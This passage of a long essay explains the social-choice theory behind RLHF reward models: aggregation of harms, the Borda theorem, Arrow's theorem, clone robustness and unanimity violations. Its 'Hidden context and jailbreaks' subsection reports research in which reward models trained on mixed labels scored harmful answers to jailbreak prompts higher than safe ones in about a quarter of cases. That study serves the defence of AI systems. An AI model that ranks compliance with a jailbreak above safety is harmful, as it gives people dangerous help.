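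One could avoid the conclusion by rejecting a step. The step from death to mutilation looks easiest to reject, but rejecting it means saying that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. One could also reject transitivity. Norcross illustrates this with a runaway trolley whose driver can cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs better than the headaches, and the headaches better than the death, then every choice is worse than some alternative.

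An endless series of steps could also never reach death, just as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on never reaches 1. So Norcross needs a definite, finite list of injuries and can't rely on the general claim that for every harm there is a slightly worse one. But his list is concrete, so an opponent still has to say which step is false.

A scalar reward can't represent intransitive preferences, since transitivity is one of the axioms it requires. It can't represent Lazar's principle either, because under that principle the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. In one of his cases, curing a very large number of headaches is better than saving a few people's legs if saving a large number of fingers is also possible. Without that third option, saving the legs is better. Fixed scores for the two outcomes can't produce both rankings.

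Limited aggregation also affects ties. In an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a rescuer can either save one person's life, or save another's and also cure a sore throat. Maximizing a sum always means taking the second option, but many people would toss a coin. Bourguignon and Mossé explain that without the sore throat, each person would have had a claim to a 50% chance of living, and a sore throat isn't serious enough to take that chance away.

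### When the harm is only a risk

Jones is certain to suffer if nobody helps him, but each conversation with the assistant carries only a small risk. In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) uses risk to argue that enough headaches can outweigh a death. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because the risks would kill about five of them. Running that risk is better than having a 24-hour headache, so five million risks are better than five million headaches. One death is therefore better than five million headaches.

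The argument is strongest when the people at risk also benefit. If every user is equally likely to ask the dangerous question, each expects to gain 0.2 units and lose 0.1 per conversation, so all have reason to accept the confident style in advance. Suppose instead that only the 1% of users who take several medicines are at risk. Their chance of harm is one in 100, and they lose an average of 10 units per conversation. They would refuse the confident style, but the weighted sum is the same. A small risk shared by everyone is easier to defend than a larger risk borne by a few people. This distinction also matters when a minority of annotators wants something that the majority doesn't.

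Lazar accepts that limited aggregation has to allow some risks, since otherwise nobody could drive to a shop for popcorn. He sets four conditions for a version that deals with risk:

- Small risks of comparable harms add up. Sparing more than five million people a one-in-ten-million risk of death can outweigh sparing one person a 50% risk.
- If one person's risk of a grave harm is high enough, no number of trivial harms outweighs it.
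- If the risk is low enough, trivial harms can outweigh it.
- A long series of low risks can be acceptable even if it will almost certainly harm somebody in the end.

The last condition matters most for a widely used assistant. If each conversation carries a one in 10,000 risk of poisoning, which may look acceptable, a million conversations will produce about 100 poisonings. Lazar points out that people accept this kind of predictable harm when they plant trees beside highways for their beauty, knowing that a car will eventually hit one. Some defenders of limited aggregation would reject the condition because it permits a nearly certain death in exchange for trivial benefits. Those who accept it still have to decide how low a risk must be.

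*A New Puzzle for Limited Aggregation* raises another difficulty, using an example with three islands. People on island A face the worst harm, more people on B face a somewhat smaller one, and still more on C face an even smaller one. The harms on A and B are close enough to compete, as are those on B and C, but those on A and C are not. A rescuer is between two of the islands and doesn't know which two. If they are A and B, B is farther away; if they are B and C, C is farther; and if they are A and C, A is farther. In every case, limited aggregation favors the farther island, even though the people there will suffer from the delay. But if the three cases are equally likely, always going to the nearer island gives each island the same one-in-three chance of rescue without the delay, so always going to the farther one makes everyone's prospects worse.

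Fried (2015) concludes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many proposed alternatives to adding up people's gains and losses still add them up, and that the rest work only in a few unusual cases. An assistant's style is an ordinary case in Fried's sense, because it imposes small risks on a very large number of people. The argument for aggregation is therefore fairly strong when users share the risk evenly, and much weaker when the company can tell in advance who will bear it.

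### Telling a correct trade from an error

Accepting aggregation doesn't mean accepting whatever training produces. The confident style may win because its benefits really are larger, because the reward function undervalues the harm, or because the system has failed to learn from the reward:

| Situation | Gain per conversation | True average harm | Average harm in the reward | Style with the higher true total | Style after training |
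|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trade | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Confident | Confident |
| Wrong weight (penalty capped at 10 units) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.001 | Cautious | Confident |
| Omission | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | Cautious | Confident |
| Failure to learn (too few cases) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Cautious | Confident |

The company can find out which situation it is in by writing an example of the harmful conversation and checking its reward. If the penalty is 10 units or nothing, the reward function is wrong. If the penalty is the full 1,000, the company can retrain the system with many more questions about medicines, scaled down as Christiano suggested. If the system then switches to the cautious style, it had previously failed to learn.

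If the confident style still wins, the company should check whether it left out a better option. In Norcross's dilemma, there is no other way to cure the headaches, but an assistant could be confident in general and cautious about medicines. That policy keeps nearly all of the 0.2 units and avoids the harm, so it scores higher even under a plain sum. By the standard of the sum, the original trade is correct only if no such policy is available.

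Hadfield-Menell distinguishes systems that fail to do what their designers specified from systems that effectively pursue a faulty objective. Better training methods should reduce the first kind of failure, such as not learning from rare cases. But they make a wrong weight or an omission in the reward more harmful, because a more capable system is better at exploiting the gap between the reward and what people want.

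Rewards learned from human choices are especially likely to have the wrong weights, because a labeler's choice between two answers doesn't record whether the rejected one was clumsy or dangerous.

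## A reward model trained on many people's comparisons is a voting rule

In RLHF, developers usually pool labelers' choices without tracking who made each one, so fitting the reward model also settles the labelers' disagreements. Under ideal conditions, it settles them using an eighteenth-century voting rule.

### Fitting one score to everyone's choices

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of someone preferring answer a, with hidden score r(a), to answer b, with hidden score r(b), is

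P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing the loss

L = sum over all comparisons of log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

A comparison adds about 0.05 to the loss if the chosen answer's reward is 3 higher than the rejected answer's, and about 3.05 if it is 3 lower. The sum counts each comparison once, so a labeler's influence depends on how many comparisons she makes and which answers she sees.

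The fitted scores can match the data exactly when there are two answers. With three or more, a single score per answer usually can't reproduce every percentage, so the fit has to trade off errors on some comparisons against errors on others.

### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this compromise means when labelers disagree. An answer's Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the answers it could meet. The theorem concerns an unrestricted fit, with unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer. Such a fit ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results, and their proof runs roughly as follows:

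1. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference. Calculus turns this into a condition on each answer: the average win rate that the model predicts for it must equal its average win rate in the data, which is its Borda score.
2. The predicted average win rate of an answer with score t is the average of 1 / (1 + e^−(t − r(z))) over all the answers z it could meet. This is the same function of t for every answer, if a comparison of an answer with itself counts as a tie.
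3. That function always rises with t. So one answer has a higher fitted score than another if and only if it has a higher Borda score.

Suppose 55% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 45% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats both Y and Z by 55% to 45%, so it wins every majority contest. Its Borda score is 0.55. Y wins 45% of its comparisons with X and all of its comparisons with Z, so its Borda score is 0.725. The reward model therefore gives Y the highest score. If labelers see all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.52 for Y, 0.99 for X and 0 for Z.

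| Contest | Share in the data | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 55% | 37% |
| X over Z | 55% | 73% |
| Y over Z | 100% | 82% |

The model mispredicts the result of every pairwise comparison, although its predictions for each option have the correct average. For example, the predictions for X average 55%, as they should. But Y's large majorities over Z raise its score so much that the model predicts 63% of people will prefer Y to X, when only 45% do.

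If the developers remove Z, X wins by 55% to 45%, although nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. Z is nobody's first choice, but how often it appears in the data also determines which of the other two answers the system learns to give. X gets the higher score if Z makes up less than 10% of the answers that the developers sample for comparison, and Y does if Z makes up more than 10%.

Reinforcement learning can turn a modest lead into near certainty. When training penalizes drift from the original model, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × score), where β grows as the penalty weakens. If X and Y start out equally likely, Y becomes 1.7 times as likely as X when β is 1 and about 200 times as likely when β is 10.

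The same ranking appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved that the higher an answer's Borda score, the more DPO raises its probability.

Real systems meet the theorem's assumptions only approximately. According to Stanford's textbook, developers may oversample long or controversial answers, and different people may label different kinds of pairs. Both change the effective rule. A real reward model is also a single network whose scores depend on one another, which can break even the guarantee that an answer everyone prefers scores higher than the alternative.

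### What the rule favors

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda score is an average over people. Each person contributes the share of the other answers that they rank below it. So the reward model computes a sum with fixed weights, but it first replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's position in that person's ranking.

In the table of three policies, Una and Sam each give Fast a score of 1, Balanced 0.5 and Guarded 0, and Pia gives the reverse. Fast wins with an average of 0.67, against 0.5 for Balanced and 0.33 for Guarded. Doubling Pia's utilities no longer changes the result, but hiring more labelers like her does, and Guarded wins once they provide more than half of the labels. Each person's implicit weight is therefore their share of the labels.

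Borda favors answers that many people find acceptable over answers that a smaller majority loves. In the example with X, Y and Z, nobody ranks Y last, while 45% of people rank X last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a similar case, in which three of five people like blue best but red wins on Borda points, and calls the result counterintuitive. But red may well be the better choice for the group, since the other two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last.

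Whether X or Y is better depends on how strongly people feel. If everyone's utilities are evenly spaced, at 1, 0.5 and 0, average utility equals the Borda score and Y is the better answer. But suppose the 55% get 10 units from X, 1 from Y and nothing from Z, while the 45% get 1 from Y, 0.5 from Z and nothing from X. X now has the highest average utility and a majority over each rival, but the reward model still gives Y the highest reward.

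Critics of Borda have long complained that it rewards blandness, because an answer that provokes both strong support and strong opposition loses to one that nobody minds. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of different lengths. One type of user gets 4 units of utility from a long summary, 1 from a medium one and 0 from a short one. A second type gets 0, 1 and 4 units respectively, and a third gets 1 unit from a medium summary and nothing from the others. The three types are equally common, so long and short summaries each average 1.33 units and medium ones average 1. Yet if users choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, medium summaries narrowly get the highest Borda score, winning about 50.3% of comparisons, against 49.8% for each of the other lengths.

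Borda also gives labelers a reason to lie about answers they don't care about. In the first example, the 55% who want X can pretend to prefer Z to Y. If at least 36 out of every 55 of them do this, Y's Borda score falls below X's 0.55 and X wins.

### How the strength of a preference gets lost

Now suppose there are only two answers, X and Y. Sixty percent of people slightly prefer X, getting 0.6 units of utility from it and 0.5 from Y. The other 40% get nothing from X and 1 unit from Y. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, X wins by 60% to 40%. But Y has the higher average utility, at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70, compared with 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36 for X.

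Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. That makes its answers slightly better for most students and much worse for those who can't afford college without help.

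Comparisons retain some information about how strongly people prefer an answer if people choose inconsistently. If everyone in the two-answer case followed the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, the 60% who slightly prefer X would pick it only 52.5% of the time, while the 40% would pick Y 73% of the time. Y would then win 58% of the comparisons. Careful labelers, whom developers would normally want, can make the problem worse because this information disappears as people choose more consistently. X wins once the 60% pick it more than about 83% of the time.

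Inconsistency doesn't solve the problem in general, because very different populations can produce the same data. If everyone prefers X to Y by 0.41 units, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 60% of choices will favor X. Now suppose three quarters of people prefer X by 1.37 units and one quarter prefer Y by 5. The share of choices for X is still 60%, but Y is better on average by about 0.22 units. This can happen because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A person who prefers Y by 5 units already picks it 99% of the time, so an even stronger preference would barely change the share.

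More labels of the same kind can't distinguish the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people always choose the answer they prefer, no method can reliably rank answers by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Shirali and colleagues extended this result to any continuous model of noisy choice, as long as there are at least two answers and two types of people.

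Standard reward modeling ranks answers by average utility in the special case where people's opinions vary randomly and by the same amount for every answer. Careless mistakes may roughly fit this description, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because opinions vary far more about one answer than about the others.

Ignoring the strength of preferences also has an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Borda gives the man who wanted one option out of a million no more influence than anyone else, whereas under variance normalization he could outvote hundreds of people.

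### What richer feedback adds

When labelers split evenly between two answers, asking each person to compare them again can distinguish indifference from disagreement, which one comparison per person cannot do, however many people are asked. The labelers may all be indifferent and choose at random, or half may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. Indifferent people will repeat their first choice only half the time, while people with strong preferences will almost always repeat it.

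*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. It proves that two comparisons per person are then enough to recover the whole distribution of weights in the population, given enough people. One comparison per person is also enough if people can signal that their preference is strong. A developer who knows this distribution could use a rule that penalizes inequality, since such a rule depends on how widely utilities are spread.

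Their model also allows an exception to the impossibility results, because one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility if the questions vary. Someone who gives up a lot of usefulness for a little privacy must put a heavy weight on privacy, so the shares of people who accept different trades reveal the average weights. But Ge and colleagues scale each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, as the heart-transplant team did in one of its calculations. This assumes that no one cares more than anyone else overall.

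Shirali and colleagues found another way to recover the average, using labels from one person of each type on every pair. They keep only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that everyone picks a, as opposed to everyone picking b, are the product of the individual odds:

e^(d₁) × e^(d₂) × … = e^(d₁ + d₂ + …)

where dᵢ is how much type i prefers a to b. The unanimous labels therefore depend on the sum of everyone's preferences, including their strength.

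They tested this on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, using simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary reward model agreed with the average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The method discards every label on which types disagree. Shirali and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable for a broad class of direct training methods if there are more than three types. Developers can avoid discarding labels by training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this takes more computation and requires knowing each labeler's type.

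Choices among three answers also provide more information than choices between two. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that three-way choices are necessary when labelers differ in ways nobody recorded. Halpern and colleagues cite a separate result that, under suitable conditions, asking people for the best of three answers identifies nearly everything about their preferences.

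Response times might provide similar information without any extra questions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. Evidence builds up faster when the answers' utilities are further apart. With a threshold of 5, a person takes 5 units of time on average if the utilities differ by 1, and about 23 if they differ by 0.1. The model reduces to Bradley–Terry if the times are ignored. The times can be used to weight each choice so that the average over all choices approaches the population's average preference, even if each person chooses only once.

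Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They compared its estimate of the average preference with one based on each participant's full set of choices. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the method reached about 0.998, while a Bradley–Terry fit leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is small because the Bradley–Terry fit was already close, and choices about money may be simpler than choices between long chatbot answers. The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. This assumption has the same weakness as Christiano's dollar, because a labeler who is only cautious or reads slowly would appear nearly indifferent.

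Some labelers may have no preference to report. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from splits that arise because everyone has to choose an option on the form. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) propose letting people mark two options as incomparable, such as when one drive is faster and the other is safer. Developers usually discard such pairs, but Drago and colleagues use them to infer a separate score for each objective. They also proved that with two or more objectives, no suitable model has a convex loss, which makes fitting harder because training can settle on scores that are not the best fit.

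### Hidden context and jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's income, her mood, or the instructions she received. The Borda theorem covers every kind of hidden context, so it also applies when developers combine labels for different objectives.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this with a public dataset from Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, labelers had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The team trained reward models on each half and on both together, using data that didn't indicate which objective each choice reflected. They then used the models to score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one that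 complied with the prompt. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

| Training labels | Method | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Distribution, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
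| Both | Distribution, pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of cases. Complying makes an answer much more helpful, and the single score couldn't separate that gain from the harm.

The last two rows show distributional preference learning, the team's proposed remedy. It predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, and the range is wide when labels conflict. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone, and only 53% with both. A developer could therefore detect the mixture without knowing that the labels had different purposes.

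The wider range alone doesn't prevent jailbreaks, since using the average of each range raised the jailbreak rate to 32.1%. The improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalizes answers that rank very low under some labels. The rate was still well above the 3.7% for harmlessness labels alone. The experiment measured how reward models rank prepared answers, not how often a chatbot trained with those models would comply.

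Pessimism can also hurt a minority. One version of the method describes each range only by its average and spread, so strong support from a few people widens the range in both directions. Advice about the Pell Grant could then score even lower because a few students value it so much.

### Real disagreement between groups

Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to find out how often these effects appear when real groups disagree. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Of these, 45% leaned Republican, 48% leaned Democratic and 7% did neither. The team treated the four possible answers as options to rank and estimated each group's utilities from its answers.

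The Borda winner was the third option on a scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely", although every group ranked it second or third. Average utility favored "not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of the unaffiliated. Shifting a fifth of the comparisons toward different options changed the Borda winner.

Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking in 306 (20%) and the winner in 136. In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the comparisons was enough. The choice of comparisons could therefore decide which group got its way on a substantial minority of questions. These results depend on modeled utilities for survey answers, and people might be more or less sharply divided over a chatbot's answers.

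### Taking the majority label first

Developers often collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. In the example with three answers, X wins two contests, Y one and Z none, so the reward model now ranks X first.

This prevents Y from winning just because it beats Z by a wide margin. But it treats a 55% majority as if it were unanimous, so a minority of 45% has no more influence on that pair than a minority of 5%. It also removes any information the percentages still contained about how strong people's preferences are. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot would be trained as if nobody wanted to hear about the grant.

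Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates basic principles of voting. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarizes their answer: RLHF does respect majorities if only one person labels each comparison. This is common practice, and OpenAI did it for most of InstructGPT's comparisons. But it is a weak standard, because the "majority" is then a single labeler, who may disagree with most people. In the example, the person who compares X with Y has a 45% chance of belonging to the minority, in which case the data record a win for Y.

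## Requirements that a learned reward can violate

Voting theorists often judge voting rules without knowing which result is right. They state an axiom, a requirement that any acceptable rule should meet, and prove which rules meet it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this method suits reward models when labelers have different values, because a statistical fit then has no shared truth to recover.

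Some social choice axioms need rewording before they can apply to reward models. An election has to produce a winner, while a reward model has to score any answer, including answers that nobody has compared. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) points out that axioms about choosing a single winner may therefore have no clear counterpart. It adds that very small preferences may matter less for reward models, so an axiom might apply only to differences above some margin.

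### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no voting rule can meet five modest requirements at once, if at least two people rank at least three options:

- Any rankings: the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- A group ranking: the result ranks all the options and doesn't run in circles.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
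- Independence: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No dictator: there is nobody whose preferences the group always adopts.

Every rule violates at least one of these requirements. Borda scores violate independence, which is why removing answer Z changed the order of X and Y even though nobody changed their mind about X or Y. Majority voting on each pair satisfies independence, but its results can form a cycle. Sometimes people's rankings are similar enough to avoid this problem. For example, if an odd number of people are choosing an answer length and each prefers lengths closer to their favorite, majority voting gives a consistent ranking.

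Adding up utilities avoids Arrow's theorem by using more information than rankings. When Pia doubles her scores, Guarded overtakes Fast even though nobody's ranking changes, so a sum violates independence as Arrow stated it. A sum still satisfies a weaker version, which requires the order of two policies to depend only on people's scores for those two. Avoiding the theorem also requires scores that are comparable between people. Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds if each person has a cardinal utility function but nobody can compare one person's units with another's.

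This doesn't help much with RLHF, because a reward model's cardinal scores come from choices that mostly leave out the strength of people's preferences.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and Sen's impossibility theorem about personal rights to RLHF. To illustrate Sen's theorem, suppose a chatbot can tell crude jokes to Ann, to Bob or to nobody. Ann would most like nobody to hear them, but would rather hear them herself than let Bob hear them. Bob would most like Ann to hear them, but would rather hear them himself than have nobody hear them. If each has the final say over their own jokes, "nobody" ranks above "Ann", and "Bob" ranks above "nobody". But both prefer "Ann" to "Bob", so respecting unanimity puts "Ann" above "Bob" and makes the ranking circular. Sen proved that a rule that accepts all rankings and respects unanimity can guarantee this kind of right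 to at most one person. A developer could avoid the conflict by ignoring people's preferences about what others hear, but the system would then sometimes choose one option when everyone prefers another.

### Majorities that run in circles

Majority votes can form a circle even when nobody has special rights. Suppose Una, Sam and Pia rank three answers:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
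| Una | A | B | C |
| Sam | B | C | A |
| Pia | C | A | B |

Una and Pia prefer answer A to B, Una and Sam prefer B to C, and Sam and Pia prefer C to A. Each answer therefore loses to another by two votes to one, even though each person's ranking is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

No scalar reward r can represent these majorities. That would require r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), but the differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

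If labelers see all three pairs equally often, each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. It predicts an even split on every pair, although each vote was two to one. If labelers see A and B together twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. This puts A first, although two of the three people prefer C to A. Doubling the comparisons between B and C instead would put B first, and doubling those between C and A would put C first, so the top answer depends on which pair the developers choose to have labeled more often.

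One labeler can produce the same cycle if she compares answers on three criteria and picks whichever is better on two of them. Her preferences then violate transitivity, one of the five conditions for a scalar reward.

When the utilities are available, a weighted sum can avoid the cycle by accounting for how strongly each person prefers an option. If Una cares far more about getting A than the others care about anything, A has the highest total utility, and ranking options by their totals never produces a cycle. With comparisons alone, the developers have to break the cycle somewhere without knowing who cares most.

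### Near-identical answers

Language models often give the same answer in many wordings. A paraphrase reveals almost nothing new about what people want, so adding one to the training data should barely change the rewards. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turned this idea into an axiom, robustness to approximate clones. For any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding a new answer within ε of an existing one has two results:

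- The two answers receive rewards within δ of each other.
- No existing answer's reward changes by more than δ.

The axiom assumes that the data show the true share of people who prefer each answer in every pair. Any failure to satisfy it therefore comes from the fitting method, not from too few labels.

The standard fit fails because an answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with. In the earlier example, 55% of people rank the answers X, Y, Z and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. With one copy of each answer, Y's fitted score is about 0.53 higher than X's. Adding another copy of Z raises that lead to about 1.00, because everyone prefers Y to Z, and Y is now compared with Z more often. A more exact copy doesn't reduce the effect.

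Adding copies of an answer can also reverse the order of X and Y. X overtakes Y when Z makes up less than 10% of the answers. Adding eight paraphrases of X is enough, because Z is then one answer in 11. Adding eight paraphrases of Y has the same effect, so someone who flooded the data with versions of Y to promote it would push it below X.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the problem on one prompt, "Describe Paris". They used a language model to write descriptions and to play three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. A neural network trained on the original comparisons gave romance the highest average reward. When the team added near-copies of some descriptions and retrained the network, it gave art the highest average reward instead.

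To fix this, they give each answer a weight that reflects how different it is from the others. They treat every possible answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of that space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. When fitting the reward, they multiply each comparison's loss by the weights of both answers.

Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1 and the data contain answers at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third answer is added at (0.9, 1), its weight is about 0.395 and the original's falls to 0.025. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the original's 0.375, and the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the weighted fit meets their axiom if people's utilities change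 gradually across the space. In the Paris test, the weighted fit's average rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same after the team added the copies.

The result now depends on how the developers measure similarity. Developers commonly have a language model convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure the distance between embeddings. But "take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" might be close together, even though people have strong preferences between them. The weighted fit also still ranks answers by a Borda score. With three answers X, Y and Z, X comes first only if Z's region fills less than 10% of the space. So the developers no longer have to control how often each answer appears, but their choice of embedding, distance measure and boundary for the space can decide the winner.

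The proof is also hard to apply in practice because it assumes many comparisons of every pair of answers, while developers often generate new answers for each comparison and use them only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first. They also say their test doesn't show how common harmful duplicates are in real data.

### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

Every standard voting rule respects unanimity, and so does the Bradley–Terry fit when each answer has its own adjustable score. But a real reward model must score answers it has never seen, so it calculates every score from shared parameters. Ge and colleagues proved that such a model can rank one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first.

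"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" studies linear rewards, which multiply each feature of an answer by a fitted weight and add the results. Fitting one is equivalent to training only the last layer of a neural network while the rest stays fixed. The paper proves that for the Bradley–Terry loss, and for each of a broad family of other convex losses, there is a set of answers and a group of people for which the best-fitting linear reward violates unanimity. This can happen even if the developers know everyone's complete ranking.

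Suppose answers differ only in how many explanatory paragraphs and worked examples they contain. Sixty percent of users like long answers, gaining 1 unit of utility from each paragraph and 2 from each example. The other 40% want short answers and lose 2 units for each paragraph and 1 for each example. Replacing a paragraph with an example raises every user's utility by 1 unit.

The developers collect some comparisons between answers that differ by one paragraph and others between answers that differ by two examples. In both cases, 60% of users choose the longer answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60–40 split corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.41, so the fitted weights are about 0.41 for each paragraph and 0.20 for each example. Replacing a paragraph with an example therefore lowers the reward by about 0.20, although every user prefers the change.

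The developers could add comparisons that offer exactly this replacement. If these made up 2% of the data, and the other two kinds made up 49% each, the replacement would still lower the reward by about 0.09. Raising the replacement's score requires more weight on examples or less on paragraphs, and either change makes predictions worse for the other 98%. The order becomes correct only when the added comparisons make up about 4% of the data.

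Adding the users' actual utilities would have avoided this failure, because any sum with positive weights rises when everyone gains from a change. The failure comes from combining comparison data, which don't record how strongly users prefer one option to another, with a model that can't adjust one pair's scores without affecting others.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes the limit on how far scores can spread as a budget. When people disagree about a pair, moving its two scores apart improves the fit for one group but worsens it for the other, so the scores can't spread indefinitely. Fitting uses the available spread where it reduces the loss most, which gives large or common differences the most influence. A small, rare difference may get the wrong sign even when everyone agrees about it.

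More flexible models can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the size of the parameters. Their proof for polynomials works roughly as follows:

1. Two groups, with two thirds and one third of the people, disagree about almost every pair of answers. The proof places enough answers to determine the best-fitting polynomial completely.
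2. It adds one more answer, very close to an existing one, and positions it so that both groups prefer it.
3. The best polynomial is already falling in the direction of the new answer, so it gives that answer a lower score. Because the two answers are so close, the mistake adds almost nothing to the loss.

The construction needs four answers for a linear reward and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. For a neural network with a hidden layer of 100 units, the proof uses about 1.5 million carefully placed answers. The theorem shows that no fixed amount of flexibility guarantees unanimity, but it gives no reason to expect frequent violations in a large model. The two answers in the proof are nearly identical, so a rule that ignored differences below some margin might not count the mistake. The example with paragraphs is more worrying because the change that the reward gets wrong is not small.

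Thousands of labelers rarely all agree, so the axiom matters more when developers combine a few principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, written principles guide the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. If helpfulness and harmlessness are the only two, they will often rank two answers the same way, and violating the axiom means giving the higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful.

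One possible remedy is to penalize the reward model only when it disagrees with a majority. Ge and colleagues showed that this makes a linear reward follow the majorities whenever they form a ranking that a linear reward can reproduce. But the reward can still violate unanimity, because the penalty depends only on which side won, so a 51% vote counts the same as a unanimous one. They therefore designed a rule that fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it chooses the answer with the most majority wins that a linear reward can still place there, and it never places an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. This rule satisfies both the unanimity and majority requirements, but using it means replacing the loss functions that developers normally use.

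*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a method that developers can implement. On synthetic and real preference data, the method produced fewer violations of both axioms than the standard linear fit. Making it efficient for large numbers of answers remains an open problem.

Hollender and Kraiczy would change the data instead. They proved that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference equally and all the differences have the same size, though it can still go against a majority. In the example, using pairs that differ by one example instead of two would raise the weight on examples to 0.41, and even a few comparisons of the replacement itself would then produce the right order. Real answers differ in thousands of ways, so collecting perfectly even data isn't realistic, but developers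 could get closer to it by resampling or reweighting the data they have.

### How much welfare can be lost

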